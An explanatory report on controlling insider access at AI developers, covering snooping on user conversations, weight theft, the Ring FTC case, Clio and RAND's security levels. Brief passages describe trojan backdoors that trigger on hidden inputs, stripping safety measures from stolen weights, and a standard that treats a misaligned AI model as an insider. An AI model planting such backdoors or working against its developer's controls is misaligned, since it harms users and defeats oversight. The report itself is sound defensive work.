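# Preventing insider abuse of user data and model access at AI developers

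## What insiders at an AI developer can reach and misuse

An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, such as an employee, contractor, executive or system administrator. Insider abuse is when they use that access for anything other than their job. Banks, hospitals and police forces have dealt with it for decades. Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now face it too, and they hold some things that banks and hospitals never had.

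Most computer security tries to keep strangers out, but an insider doesn't need to break in, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on sabotaged AI models. A company can't simply take away insiders' access, because they need it to do their work. It is hard to tell proper use from misuse when the same person's permissions allow both.

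### Four things within reach

Users' conversations and files are what most people picture insiders misusing. People tell chatbots about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble, and they upload contracts and unreleased company documents. Some staff need to read some of this material: investigators following up reports of abuse, engineers tracing faults that users report, contractors grading answers to improve the next model, and lawyers responding to court orders. Snooping is looking at a person's records or conversations without a work reason, usually out of curiosity or because of a personal tie, such as looking up an ex-partner. It harms the user rather than the company, and a single conversation can be enough for blackmail or stalking.

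Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Only the people who train models and those who keep them running on servers need to handle the weights; everyone else can use the model through an interface. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe weights as the end product of a developer's whole investment, so a thief gets the result of the data, computing and research without paying for any of it. The developer cannot recover control of a copy once it is outside. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that the new holder can train away the safety measures or use the model for their own AI research. They also count the weights of retired models as sensitive if those models are still highly capable.

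Access to code and research secrets is harder to restrict. Nearly every researcher and engineer needs some of them every day, and research goes faster when colleagues can see each other's failed experiments. A rival who learns which ideas worked can avoid spending time on the failures. File permissions also can't protect the knowledge that people remember or discuss in meetings, which is a large share of the total.

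Some insiders can also change how the running model behaves. A developer steers a deployed model with written instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and anyone who can edit them can change the answers that a very large number of users get at once. The engineers who maintain the product need that power. Training can also be used to change the model's behaviour, but more slowly. Reese and colleagues' programme studied "trojans", hidden behaviours that lie dormant in ordinary testing and appear only when a particular trigger is in the input. It found ways to detect some of them, but the methods worked less well on large models, and removing a trojan completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. A developer that discovers sabotage may therefore be unable to show that the repaired model is clean, which is a strong reason to prefer stopping the change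 beforehand.

Developers make internal "helpful-only" variants of their models, which lack the public product's safety filters, because testers need to know the worst a model could do. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic recently used such a variant of its Mythos Preview model in a trial of how much AI helps people with virology tasks. Employees may also have access to new models before the public does. Mythos Preview was in internal use for about six weeks before Anthropic announced it, and GPT-4 for roughly six months before OpenAI released it. An employee with access at that stage could, in principle, use the model for a cyberattack or for work on a biological weapon. An insider gains little by misusing an internal model if it offers little that public models do not, so Delaney and colleagues ask developers to measure the difference.

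### Who the insiders are

Insiders misuse access for different motives, and most controls work against only some of those motives. The best-known breakdown comes from health care. In 2018 Verizon, a telecoms company that publishes a yearly analysis of data breaches, attributed 48% of cases involving health-care insiders to money, 31% to fun or curiosity, and 10% to convenience (Fortune, 2018). The curious insiders looked up celebrities or their own relatives.

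A curious employee has no plan and little at stake. The thought that someone will notice is probably enough to stop many of them.

Careless insiders do not think of what they are doing as wrong. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives the example of staff who paste company material into AI services that their employer has not approved. This is now the third most common non-malicious insider action detected by data-loss monitoring, and its share has grown fourfold in a year. Source code is the most common thing people paste, while research and technical documents turn up in 3.2% of the policy violations. At an AI developer, the outside service might well belong to a competitor. An automatic block helps, and so does an approved tool that is just as convenient.

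Aggrieved insiders want to do damage or expose something, and some expect to be caught. The threat of dismissal does little to deter someone who has already decided to leave, but a rule that no one can make a sensitive change alone is still an obstacle.

Insiders seeking profit want to stay hidden. They may take only material their job allows them to open, then use it at a new employer or in their own company. Narrow permissions do not prevent this, because these insiders are supposed to have access. Limits on outgoing data are better suited to the problem, which begins when the files leave.

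A recruit working for a rival or a state may look like an excellent colleague, and can draw on that sponsor's money and expertise. Some act under threat, so Delaney and colleagues ask whether staff who think they are being targeted can report it confidentially. They say that even excellent vetting will miss some foreign agents. They also quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of one of the company's main security standards and said that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". A control that works well against snooping could therefore do almost nothing to stop the most dangerous insider, and the developer may know this.

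Concern about states is high across the field. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what matters most in AI security. The top answer was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. This ranking is based on opinions rather than a count of incidents, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, according to its disclosure statement.

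Executives can approve their own exceptions or tell a subordinate to look at the data for them, and the people who review suspicious access usually report to them ultimately. Requiring a second person's approval is a weak safeguard when that person's pay depends on the first. System administrators have a similar technical advantage because they run the systems that grant permissions and store the records. People can also move from one category to another. Someone who first looks up a famous user out of curiosity may later be offered money for what they found.

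### Permissions and logs

Least privilege is one of three ideas that underlie nearly every defence against these insiders. It means giving each person only the access their job needs, for only as long as they need it. An engineer who must fix a fault on Tuesday gets access to the affected system that day and loses it afterwards.

Role-based access is the usual way to approximate this in a large organisation. Permissions attach to a job role, so an employee who moves from customer support to marketing loses the support permissions. This is easy to administer but rather coarse, because every abuse investigator gets the same access, including one who holds a grudge. In practice, people also tend to have more access than they need, particularly outside vendors and contractors. *Third-Party Access Cybersecurity Threats and Precautions*, a survey of health-care organisations, notes that vendors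 and contractors may have more access than their work requires, which also makes them attractive to hackers. A hacker who takes over such an account can do whatever its owner could.

An audit log records who opened or changed what, and when. A patient interviewed in *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* argued that access should be "need-based" and that "who viewed what information and when should be visible to the patient". A log doesn't block anything by itself. It helps only if someone reads it or staff believe that someone does, and it can show that an employee opened a record at 14:03 but not why.

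### Why the evidence comes from hospitals

Misuse is common enough in hospitals to measure whether any of these safeguards reduce it. Hospitals give many staff broad access because a patient can die if staff are locked out of a record in an emergency. US law requires hospitals to log activity in systems that hold patient data. Each record belongs to a named person, so an investigator can check whether the patient was the employee's neighbour, colleague or former spouse. Researchers have also run trials on real snooping. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports one in which a hospital emailed warnings to staff after they looked at a record improperly. AI developers have published very little comparable evidence.

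The most quoted estimate is that staff cause about a quarter of health care data breaches. It comes from John Jiang of Michigan State University and Ge Bai of Johns Hopkins University, who reviewed nearly 1,150 breach reports and reclassified the causes, according to *Health care providers* (2018) in MSUToday, Michigan State's news service. Much newer figures are available from Verizon and from Ignatovski's *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (2026), which analyzes sixteen years of reports to the US health department.

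| Source | What it counts | Share linked to staff | Share linked to hacking or outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Bai, in MSUToday | Nearly 1,150 US health breaches, 2009–2017 | About 25% unauthorised access or disclosure | 12% hacking |
| Ignatovski | 6,612 US health breaches, 2009–2025 | 22.4% unauthorised access or disclosure | 54.9% hacking |
| Verizon, health care | 1,438 breaches, October 2024 to November 2025 | 19% internal | 81% external |
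| Verizon, all industries | More than 22,000 breaches, same period | 3% misuse of access | 61% system intrusion |

Jiang and colleagues (2022) attribute the quarter to employees' unauthorised access, but Jiang's explanation in 2018 also included staff who took data home or forwarded it to a personal account, and email mistakes such as sending a message to the wrong person. Verizon's 19% likewise includes honest errors, which are a chronic problem in health care. The share that involves deliberate misuse must be smaller than either figure, but nobody has established by how much.

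The table mainly reflects growth in hacking, which rose from 4% of reported health breaches in 2010 to about 81% in 2023 and 2024, rather than better behaviour by hospital staff. Without hacking and theft, Ignatovski's yearly totals leave 56 reports for 2010 and 93 for 2024. These remaining reports combine unauthorised access with lost devices and careless disposal, so they are only a rough guide, but their number did not fall. Their share fell because the total grew so much.

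The bigger gap is that the federal list covers only breaches that affect 500 people or more, so a nurse who reads one neighbour's file does not appear on it. Breach statistics are therefore close to useless for measuring snooping, and hospitals' own access logs are better evidence.

That evidence applies only partly to AI developers. A hospital employee who snoops usually exposes one patient at a time and often does it again, which gives the hospital more chances to notice, and a warning after the first offence can prevent the second. With model weights, the first offence may be the only one, because a single copied file can be the whole loss. Measures that stop the copy from leaving are therefore worth much more for weights than measures that catch people afterwards.

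The other difference is that access to conversations is harder to check than access to patient records, though the two are otherwise much alike. A hospital can often explain an access from its own records, because the patient had an appointment with that doctor or was staying on that nurse's ward. A chatbot conversation has no equivalent of an appointment, so unless the developer makes staff record a reason, such as the number of the abuse report they are investigating, a reviewer can see that someone opened the conversation but has nothing to check that against.

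### Incidents on the public record

No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights was public as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and none appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. In the most similar recent event, outside criminals broke into the AI infrastructure company Fireworks in October 2026 and took datasets and other AI-related data, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Greig does not mention weights. The lack of confirmed thefts is at most mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer might not notice a theft, and one that did notice would have reasons to keep quiet.

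More cases involve secrets and sabotage. Reese and colleagues list insider incidents at Google, Yahoo and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, where an intern reportedly sabotaged a model's training. A US jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The allegation has not yet been tried.

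That same week, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple denies the claims and says its own review found nothing to support them (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*, 2026).

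None of these cases involves an employee reading users' conversations, but that may be more because such abuse goes unnoticed than because it is rare. A company that loses its own secrets can sue or call the police, whereas a user will normally never know that an employee has read their conversation.

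## Limiting who can read users' conversations

Denying employees access to users' conversations prevents snooping, but some staff need to read them. The practical aim is therefore to give one person access to one conversation, for a reason someone can check, and to remove that access afterward.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an automated filter flags a conversation as a possible threat against someone, and an abuse investigator at the developer must decide whether to close the account. The investigator starts with no access to anyone's conversations and asks the system to open this one.

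The system confirms the investigator's identity and checks that their role, such as abuse investigation rather than marketing, allows them to request access to users' conversations. This is stricter than ordinary role-based access because the role only permits the request and doesn't grant access by itself.

The investigator then gives a reason. A case number works much better than a sentence of free text, because software can check that the case exists, is still open, belongs to this investigator and concerns this user. Norwegian hospitals have tried a similar system called "decision-based access". When a surgeon records a decision that a patient should come back in a year, that record lets the doctor who does the check-up open the patient's file. Hystad's 2014 master's thesis on access to Norwegian patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, found almost no evidence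 on how well this worked, although most of the country's hospitals were adopting it.

If the checks pass, the investigator can read the flagged conversation for, say, two hours, but not the user's other conversations. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a way to apply such limits when hospital staff need a record in an emergency. The system issues a digitally signed token that states how much of the record the holder may see and for how long, and the software that controls access to the records enforces those limits.

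The system logs the investigator's name, the conversation, the time and the case number before it displays any text. Access expires automatically after two hours. Without automatic expiry, permissions accumulate because people rarely ask to give up access they no longer use.

This procedure is sometimes too slow or too narrow, so most hospital systems also have an emergency override, called "break the glass". It lets someone open a normally closed record by stating a reason, which the system logs for later review. Hystad lists the usual precautions: staff must retype their password, they see only part of the record at a time, and their access expires. Under Norway's security code for the health sector, hospitals should also follow up every emergency use as a deviation from normal practice.

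### When exceptions become routine

All of this depends on exceptions staying rare. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system. Permissions there followed job roles, but staff could bypass them when a role didn't cover what they needed. Rostad and Edsberg looked at how often staff did this and what reasons they gave, and concluded that the practice was too frequent and widespread to be considered an exception.

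Hystad gives figures from Rostad's analysis of one month at eight hospitals in central Norway, where staff had two ways around the normal permissions. They used the emergency override 67 times, or about twice a day across all eight hospitals, and a compliance officer could look into every use. The other way was a general exception for lawful, ordinary access that no one had foreseen when setting the permissions. Staff used it 54,096 times, or about 1,800 times a day, which was 17% of all record openings.

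*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, gives figures by patient and by user for what appear to be the same logs. Staff had authorised themselves to open about half of roughly 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so. These shares are higher than 17% because a patient or user is counted after a single exceptional opening.

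Rostad and Edsberg found that reviewers couldn't feasibly use the stated reasons to separate proper use from snooping. The log was enormous, and most reasons were either stock phrases from a menu or too vague to help. The menu in one widely used Norwegian system includes "teaching" and "enquiry from the patient's relatives". A nurse looking up a neighbour can pick either as easily as a nurse with a real need, and nothing else in the entry would show the difference.

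Staff also stop thinking about the question. Hystad cites a study at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where a third of the people who used the exception most did not consciously choose a reason. When researchers interviewed 17 heavy users, about half called the procedure irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

Rostad and Edsberg found that a few reasons did contain real information. Those reasons showed which legitimate needs the permissions had missed, and so how to redesign the permissions to need fewer exceptions. An AI developer could treat its own override log the same way. If engineers use the override every week to fix the same kind of fault, the developer should create a narrow permission for that fault, so that the remaining overrides are few enough to read. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) explored a separate remedy that works on the log itself, which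 is to explain each access afterwards using other hospital data.

The identity check can also fail when staff share logins. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, found that staff at two of four hospital trusts had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* reports that staff at two small Swedish hospitals left the patient registration system logged in all day for everyone to use. Activity is then recorded under the name of whoever logged in first, even if someone else was using the system. Much of this happens because ward staff share computers and are in a hurry. Most engineers have their own laptops, so an AI developer can require personal logins with far less disruption.

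### Why hospitals keep access broad

When in doubt, hospitals allow access to records, unlike banks and railway signalling systems, which refuse access. Emergencies are the main reason, but Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), points out that care in general is hard to predict, so strict rules can't cover everyone who will need a record.

Access to records can be too narrow and too broad at the same time. In a Norwegian survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers that Hystad cites, 26.5% said that missing access had stopped them from doing part of their job, and 17.6% admitted having read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. Permissions tended to follow departments while patients moved between them, so a doctor could be locked out of the record of a patient they were treating but still able to read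 records from a ward they never visited. Loosening or tightening all permissions together would not fix both problems.

Convenience is another reason organizations give staff broad access. Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway introduced decision-based access in 2012 but gave staff wider permissions than it had planned, partly because the software couldn't follow every course of treatment and partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Other Norwegian hospitals told the country's privacy regulator that logging gave patients enough protection and that working out what access each employee needed would take too much effort.

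IMY, the Swedish privacy regulator, reviewed all of Sweden's regional health authorities and concluded that training staff, having them sign secrecy undertakings and checking logs do not excuse a care provider from analysing who needs which data. It also found that giving everyone in the same profession the same access isn't enough. IMY was making a legal judgement and did not measure how much snooping tighter permissions prevent.

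Access to medical records can extend well beyond any clinical purpose. In 2023 HHS, the US health department, announced a settlement with Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state over security guards who had looked at the records of 419 people. The Hospitalist, a medical news magazine, reported that 23 emergency department guards had allegedly used their own logins. They could see names, addresses, dates of birth, insurance details and some treatment notes. The hospital paid $240,000 and accepted two years of monitoring, without admitting guilt.

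Paul Redding, who works for a company that sells privacy compliance software, told The Hospitalist that no one had ever been able to explain to him why guards would have access to patient records. Denying guards access to treatment notes does not endanger patients. A proper role check would have prevented the episode without anyone having to guess at the guards' motives or read the access logs. Yakima is therefore about the clearest case for least privilege, but it is also an easy one, since most snooping in hospitals involves people whose jobs do require access to records.

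The argument for letting staff skip approval in an emergency is much weaker for AI developers than for hospitals. Making an engineer wait ten minutes for permission to read a faulty conversation only delays a repair. Abuse investigations, support requests and court orders come with case numbers, so a developer can tie access to a case more easily than a hospital can when a patient has just collapsed.

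The closest equivalent to a medical emergency is a user who seems about to hurt someone. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others to a small trained team, which can refer imminent threats to the police. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had discussed a user's violent conversations but had not alerted the police, months before the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Wider access would not have helped, because staff had already seen the conversations and the difficulty was deciding what to do about them. A few trained people on call day and night can handle these emergencies without opening conversations to the rest of the company.

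### Ring's gradual tightening

Ring, the home camera company that Amazon bought in 2018, resembles an AI developer more than a hospital does, because it held intimate recordings from a very large number of homes and its engineers wanted to use them to improve the product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, sued Ring in 2023. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) describes in unusual detail how the company allegedly narrowed access in stages. Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the court order that the FTC (2023) obtained.

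| Period | Who could view customers' videos | Misuse the FTC alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2017 | Every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine | An employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women |
| From September 2017 | Customer service agents with the customer's consent; hundreds of other staff without limits | An employee watched a female colleague's stored videos |
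| From February 2018 | Engineers with a business need | A contractor tried to open an unauthorised route to videos; an employee told a customer's ex-husband about the customer's recordings; another employee secretly watched people he had given cameras to |
| From February 2019 | Most staff only with the customer's consent | The last of these cases went on until September 2019 |

From the beginning, Ring's employee handbook banned misuse of data, and staff signed an agreement that did the same. But the company gave no privacy or security training before May 2018, and until July 2017 nothing stopped an employee from downloading any customer's videos and keeping them. A customer service agent helping one household could also watch videos from thousands of others that had never asked for help.

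The first case came to light because a colleague noticed and told her supervisor. The supervisor initially dismissed the report, saying it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts, and took it further only after noticing that the man watched only videos of "pretty girls". An underrated drawback of broad access is that it makes abuse harder to notice. When everyone's job seems to involve browsing thousands of customers' accounts, someone doing so for the wrong reasons appears to be working hard. If engineers had needed to give a reason for opening each account, the same behaviour would have stood out within days.

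The table can't be used to measure how much misuse each restriction prevented, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported in any of the four periods. The FTC says Ring had no basic means of detecting improper viewing before February 2019 and learned of the known cases only because people reported them. The case is still good evidence that open access leads to misuse.

The later incidents show the limits of permissions. No access rule can stop an employee who legitimately knows something about a customer from telling the customer's ex-husband. But permissions can help in cases like the colleague's, where an employee found her camera by searching for her email address. A company can remove that ability from most staff without stopping them from working on videos. Searching for a particular person is far more useful to a snooper than reading material that arrives at random.

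The settlement the FTC announced required Ring to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds, put new safeguards on human review of videos and tell the agency about any future unauthorised access. Ring also had to delete models and algorithms it developed from videos it had reviewed unlawfully, which could be a much heavier penalty for an AI developer than the payment. Ring responded that it now restricts employees' access to stored videos and that they cannot view livestreams.

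In a note to clients, *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions for Violations* (2023), the law firm WilmerHale points out that the FTC treated overly broad employee access as an unfair practice in itself. The firm tells AI companies in particular to take notice. On that reading, a developer that lets too many people open users' conversations may be breaking US law even if no one can prove that they snooped.

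### What AI developers tell users

The large developers all reserve the right to have people read some conversations. According to their privacy notices and help pages for consumer products in 2025, they differed mainly in how freely they used that right.

| Developer | Who may read | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Authorised staff and outside service providers | Abuse or security investigations, support requests, legal matters, and improving models unless the user opts out |
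| Anthropic | By default nobody; designated safety staff where needed | When the user sends feedback, or to enforce the usage rules |
| Google | Trained reviewers, including outside companies | A sample of Gemini chats, to improve its services |
| Meta | Reviewers, with no narrow limit on who they are | Meta may review conversations with its AI by machine or by hand |
| xAI | A limited number of authorised staff | Improving the model, investigating misuse or security incidents, legal duties |

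OpenAI also told users that it logs all access to their content and trains staff before giving them access. Google was the bluntest of the five, warning people not to type anything into Gemini that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It also kept reviewed chats for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deleted their history.

Among the reasons for reading users' conversations, "improving the model" needs the closest scrutiny, because the work never ends and any conversation could be useful for it. An abuse investigation, by contrast, concerns one account and ends when the case closes. Besides keeping users' words out of a model, opting out of training therefore takes their conversations out of the largest pool that people read from.

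Keeping conversations for less time also reduces the risk of snooping, since nobody can read deleted text. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days if not. The longer period gives someone misusing their access up to about sixty times as long to find a conversation.

All these notices describe rules, but they leave out how many people have access on a given day, how often they use it, how often they use an override and how many cases of improper access the company has found. Norwegian hospitals learned from such figures that their exceptions had become routine. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether an AI developer's system is closer to the one in the investigator example or to Ring's in 2017. Norwegian patients can also ask who has opened their record, and the developers'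 notices describe no equivalent for conversations.

A developer's internal access limits also don't prevent a court from ordering it to hand over conversations. In January 2026, a US federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the news publishers suing it. OpenAI's internal permissions don't apply to the publishers' lawyers and experts.

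### Contractors who read chats and watch footage

Contractors who grade chatbots' answers do much of the reading of users' conversations. In August 2025, Business Insider reported on contract workers whom Meta had hired through two outside firms, Outlier and Alignerr. The workers said they regularly read real conversations with Meta's AI that included users' names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies, some of them explicit. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and gives them rules for handling any they do see. The following month, workers at xAI told Business Insider that they had transcribed users' spoken conversations with its chatbot Grok, many of them sexual.

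Reviewing video can invade privacy more than reviewing text. Early in 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, interviewed workers in Nairobi who labelled video from Meta's smart glasses for the contractor Sama. The workers described seeing bank cards and people undressing and using the bathroom. Software was supposed to blur faces, but they said it sometimes failed. People who walked past someone wearing the glasses had not agreed to any terms.

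The workers were reviewing material their employer had assigned them, so this was not snooping. But their accounts show that removing the account name does little to hide who users are when they include their names in the text or their faces in pictures. The accounts come from small numbers of workers who spoke to journalists, so they establish that identifiable material reached reviewers but don't reliably show how often.

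A developer can make grading conversations much less useful to someone with bad intentions. A grader who receives conversations at random, one at a time, with no search box, can't look up an ex-partner. Software can remove names and numbers before the grader sees them, and the grading tool can block copying and downloading. The developer can reserve conversations on the most sensitive topics, such as health and sex, for a smaller group of its own staff, or exclude them from grading. A grader might still recognise someone or keep a detail worth selling. Criminals bribe outsourced support staff for such details, so how a contractor pays and supervises its graders matters as well as its software.

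### Studying conversations without reading them

A developer can also reduce how many conversations its staff need to read. Many questions are about large groups of conversations, such as what people use the model for or whether a new kind of abuse is spreading. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system for answering such questions that Anthropic published in December 2024. A language model reads the conversations, and staff see only descriptions of groups of them.

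Clio first has Claude, Anthropic's model, summarise each conversation, with instructions to leave out anything that could identify the user. A request for help with a letter to a named landlord about a particular flat might become "the user wants help writing a letter about a rental dispute". Other software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers. Claude then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.

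Next, Clio drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few different users. This step provides much of the privacy protection. If only one person in the data asks about a rare disease in a small town, a description of that group would describe that person. Claude also checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still seem to reveal something private. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into broader themes for analysts to browse.

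Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the right topics about 94% of the time. They also looked for private details at each stage and found almost none in the final descriptions. Claude helped judge what was private, so this check could miss some of the same details the system misses.

Anthropic has since used Clio widely, including for the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people bring to Claude, and for a June 2025 study of emotional conversations, which started from about 4.5 million chats. A study like that would once have required people to read thousands of users' most personal messages. The safety team also uses Clio, and in one early case found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own.

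Clio leaves the link between a group and its accounts exposed, since someone had to use that link to close the spammers' accounts. The original conversations also stay in storage for as long as the ordinary retention rules allow. An employee who can change Claude's instructions or lower the minimum group size can change how much the summaries reveal, so a developer should guard those settings as closely as the conversations.

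The second weakness is that Clio's protections, though sensible, have no mathematical guarantee. *Cliopatra* (2026) tested them against an attacker who could see the output and knew only a patient's basic demographics and one symptom. The attacker recovered the patient's medical history 39% of the time. The medical chats were artificial, and an insider would need access to the published or internal results, but the finding is a good reason to doubt that a model checking for leaks will reliably catch them.

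A stronger option is differential privacy, a way of adding carefully measured randomness so that no single person's data can change the result much. Write M for the analysis, and D and D′ for two collections of data that are identical except for one person's contribution. The analysis is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any result, and δ (delta) is an allowance for exceeding that limit. When both are small, someone studying the output learns almost the same thing whether or not a particular user's data was included. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio with this guarantee. The guarantee reduces accuracy, especially on rare topics, because the randomness that hides one person can also hide a small group. This is a problem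 for safety teams because the first signs of a new kind of abuse will usually come from a small group.

OpenAI used a simpler method in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. The researchers sorted about 1.1 million conversations into preset categories, such as whether a message was for work and whether the user wanted information or a finished piece of writing. Software first removed personal details from the messages, and a language model then labeled them. The researchers worked only with the labels, so nobody on the team had to read a private ChatGPT message. To check the labels, they had people classify messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations, which users had agreed to share, and compared their labels with the model's.

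Fixed categories reveal less than free descriptions, because a label like "writing, for work" can't include a detail such as a landlord's name. But researchers can't use them to discover anything they didn't think to ask about, and Clio was built to address that limitation. Labels can also be sensitive. A record that a particular account often discusses "health" or "relationships" reveals something about its owner even without the text. The risk grows when researchers add outside data, as Chatterji and colleagues did when they studied users' occupations. They ran that analysis in a locked environment that released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

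Both approaches reduce the number of employees with a good reason to open conversations, which makes it easier to refuse everyone else. Neither developer has published figures on whether improper reading fell as a result. Investigators, support staff and graders will still need to read the conversations, and for them the developer has to rely on case numbers, short-term access and a log that someone can review.

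## Limiting who can copy or change a model

Some staff have to read conversations to do their jobs, but almost nobody has to read a model's weights. Engineers and researchers need to run the weights, train them further or measure what happens inside the model, and they can do most of that without a copy of the file. A developer can therefore restrict access to weights much more tightly than access to conversations. Preventing unauthorised changes is harder, because many employees change some part of the product every week.

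### Where the weights sit

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, sets out security levels that much of the field now uses. RAND interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts for the report, which considers five settings in which a developer has to protect weights.

| Setting | What happens to the weights | Who handles them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thousands of chips each hold and update part of the model, and the system regularly saves a full copy | Engineers who run the training job and the machines |
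| Research | Researchers train the model further or study its inner workings | Researchers, often with direct access to the file |
| Internal use | Servers run the model for staff, sometimes months before release | Engineers who run the servers |
| Public service | Many servers, often in several data centres, hold copies | Operations engineers, and sometimes a cloud company's staff |
| Another organisation's premises | A customer or partner runs its own copy | That organisation's administrators |

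Research use is the hardest to secure. Serving a model to the public repeats the same process of taking in text and returning text, but researchers often try new things. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals give the user the full weights.

Copies of a model's weights also accumulate. Training produces a series of saved versions, and researchers may copy one to another server for a quick experiment. Each copy needs guarding, because even the strictest rules on the main copy achieve little if someone has left another on a forgotten server. RAND therefore recommends that developers keep weights off laptops, store them in a few central places and search the network for stray copies.

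### RAND's five security levels

Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop, and includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Permissions by broad job role; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, on servers only; the whole relevant development team may still have access |
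| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | No direct reading of weights in normal work; caps on the number of people; two-person approval for sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption while in use; a day's wait before some code changes |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a network cut off from the outside world; nobody works on the system alone |

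RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 should stop, but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company can therefore follow good industry practice and still have little protection against its own staff.

RAND's security levels (SLs) are based on expert judgement. Nobody has compared companies at SL2 and SL3 to see which have fewer models stolen, and there is little data for such a comparison because no theft from a leading developer has been confirmed. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

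In 2024 RAND said SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted more detailed requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), concentrating on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. They work with a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they acknowledge help from the security chiefs of OpenAI and others.

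Thiergart and colleagues want to prevent sabotage as well as theft of weights, which was all RAND looked at, and to protect research code and the data going into and out of the model. They assume a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose most valuable model may hardly serve customers. They also count a misaligned AI model as an insider, but their draft has no measures specific to it.

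Most leading developers are probably nowhere near that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post by attacksurfaceai, puts them at roughly SL3. Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy recommends SL4 for the industry, according to thezvi's summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### Running a model without releasing the file

SL3 mainly requires that even authorised people work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult. RAND describes several ways to do this for different kinds of work.

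The simplest way to limit who can copy or change a model is to have staff work with it through a narrow service. To use the model, an employee sends text and gets text back. To train it further, a researcher sends in examples as lists of numbers, receives the model's results and sends back corrections, while the weights stay on the server. Security staff have to check what each service could reveal over thousands of requests, because individually harmless answers may be harmful in bulk.

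Researchers who need more freedom can upload any code to a sealed server that limits how much data they can get back. RAND gives the example of a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, which is enough for many charts and measurements but only a tiny part of a large model.

Engineers doing the most open-ended work can handle the weights freely on computers with no outside connections, in a room where nobody may carry electronics in or out. This is expensive and hard to extend to hundreds of people. It also depends on searching people at the door, which gets harder as storage devices shrink.

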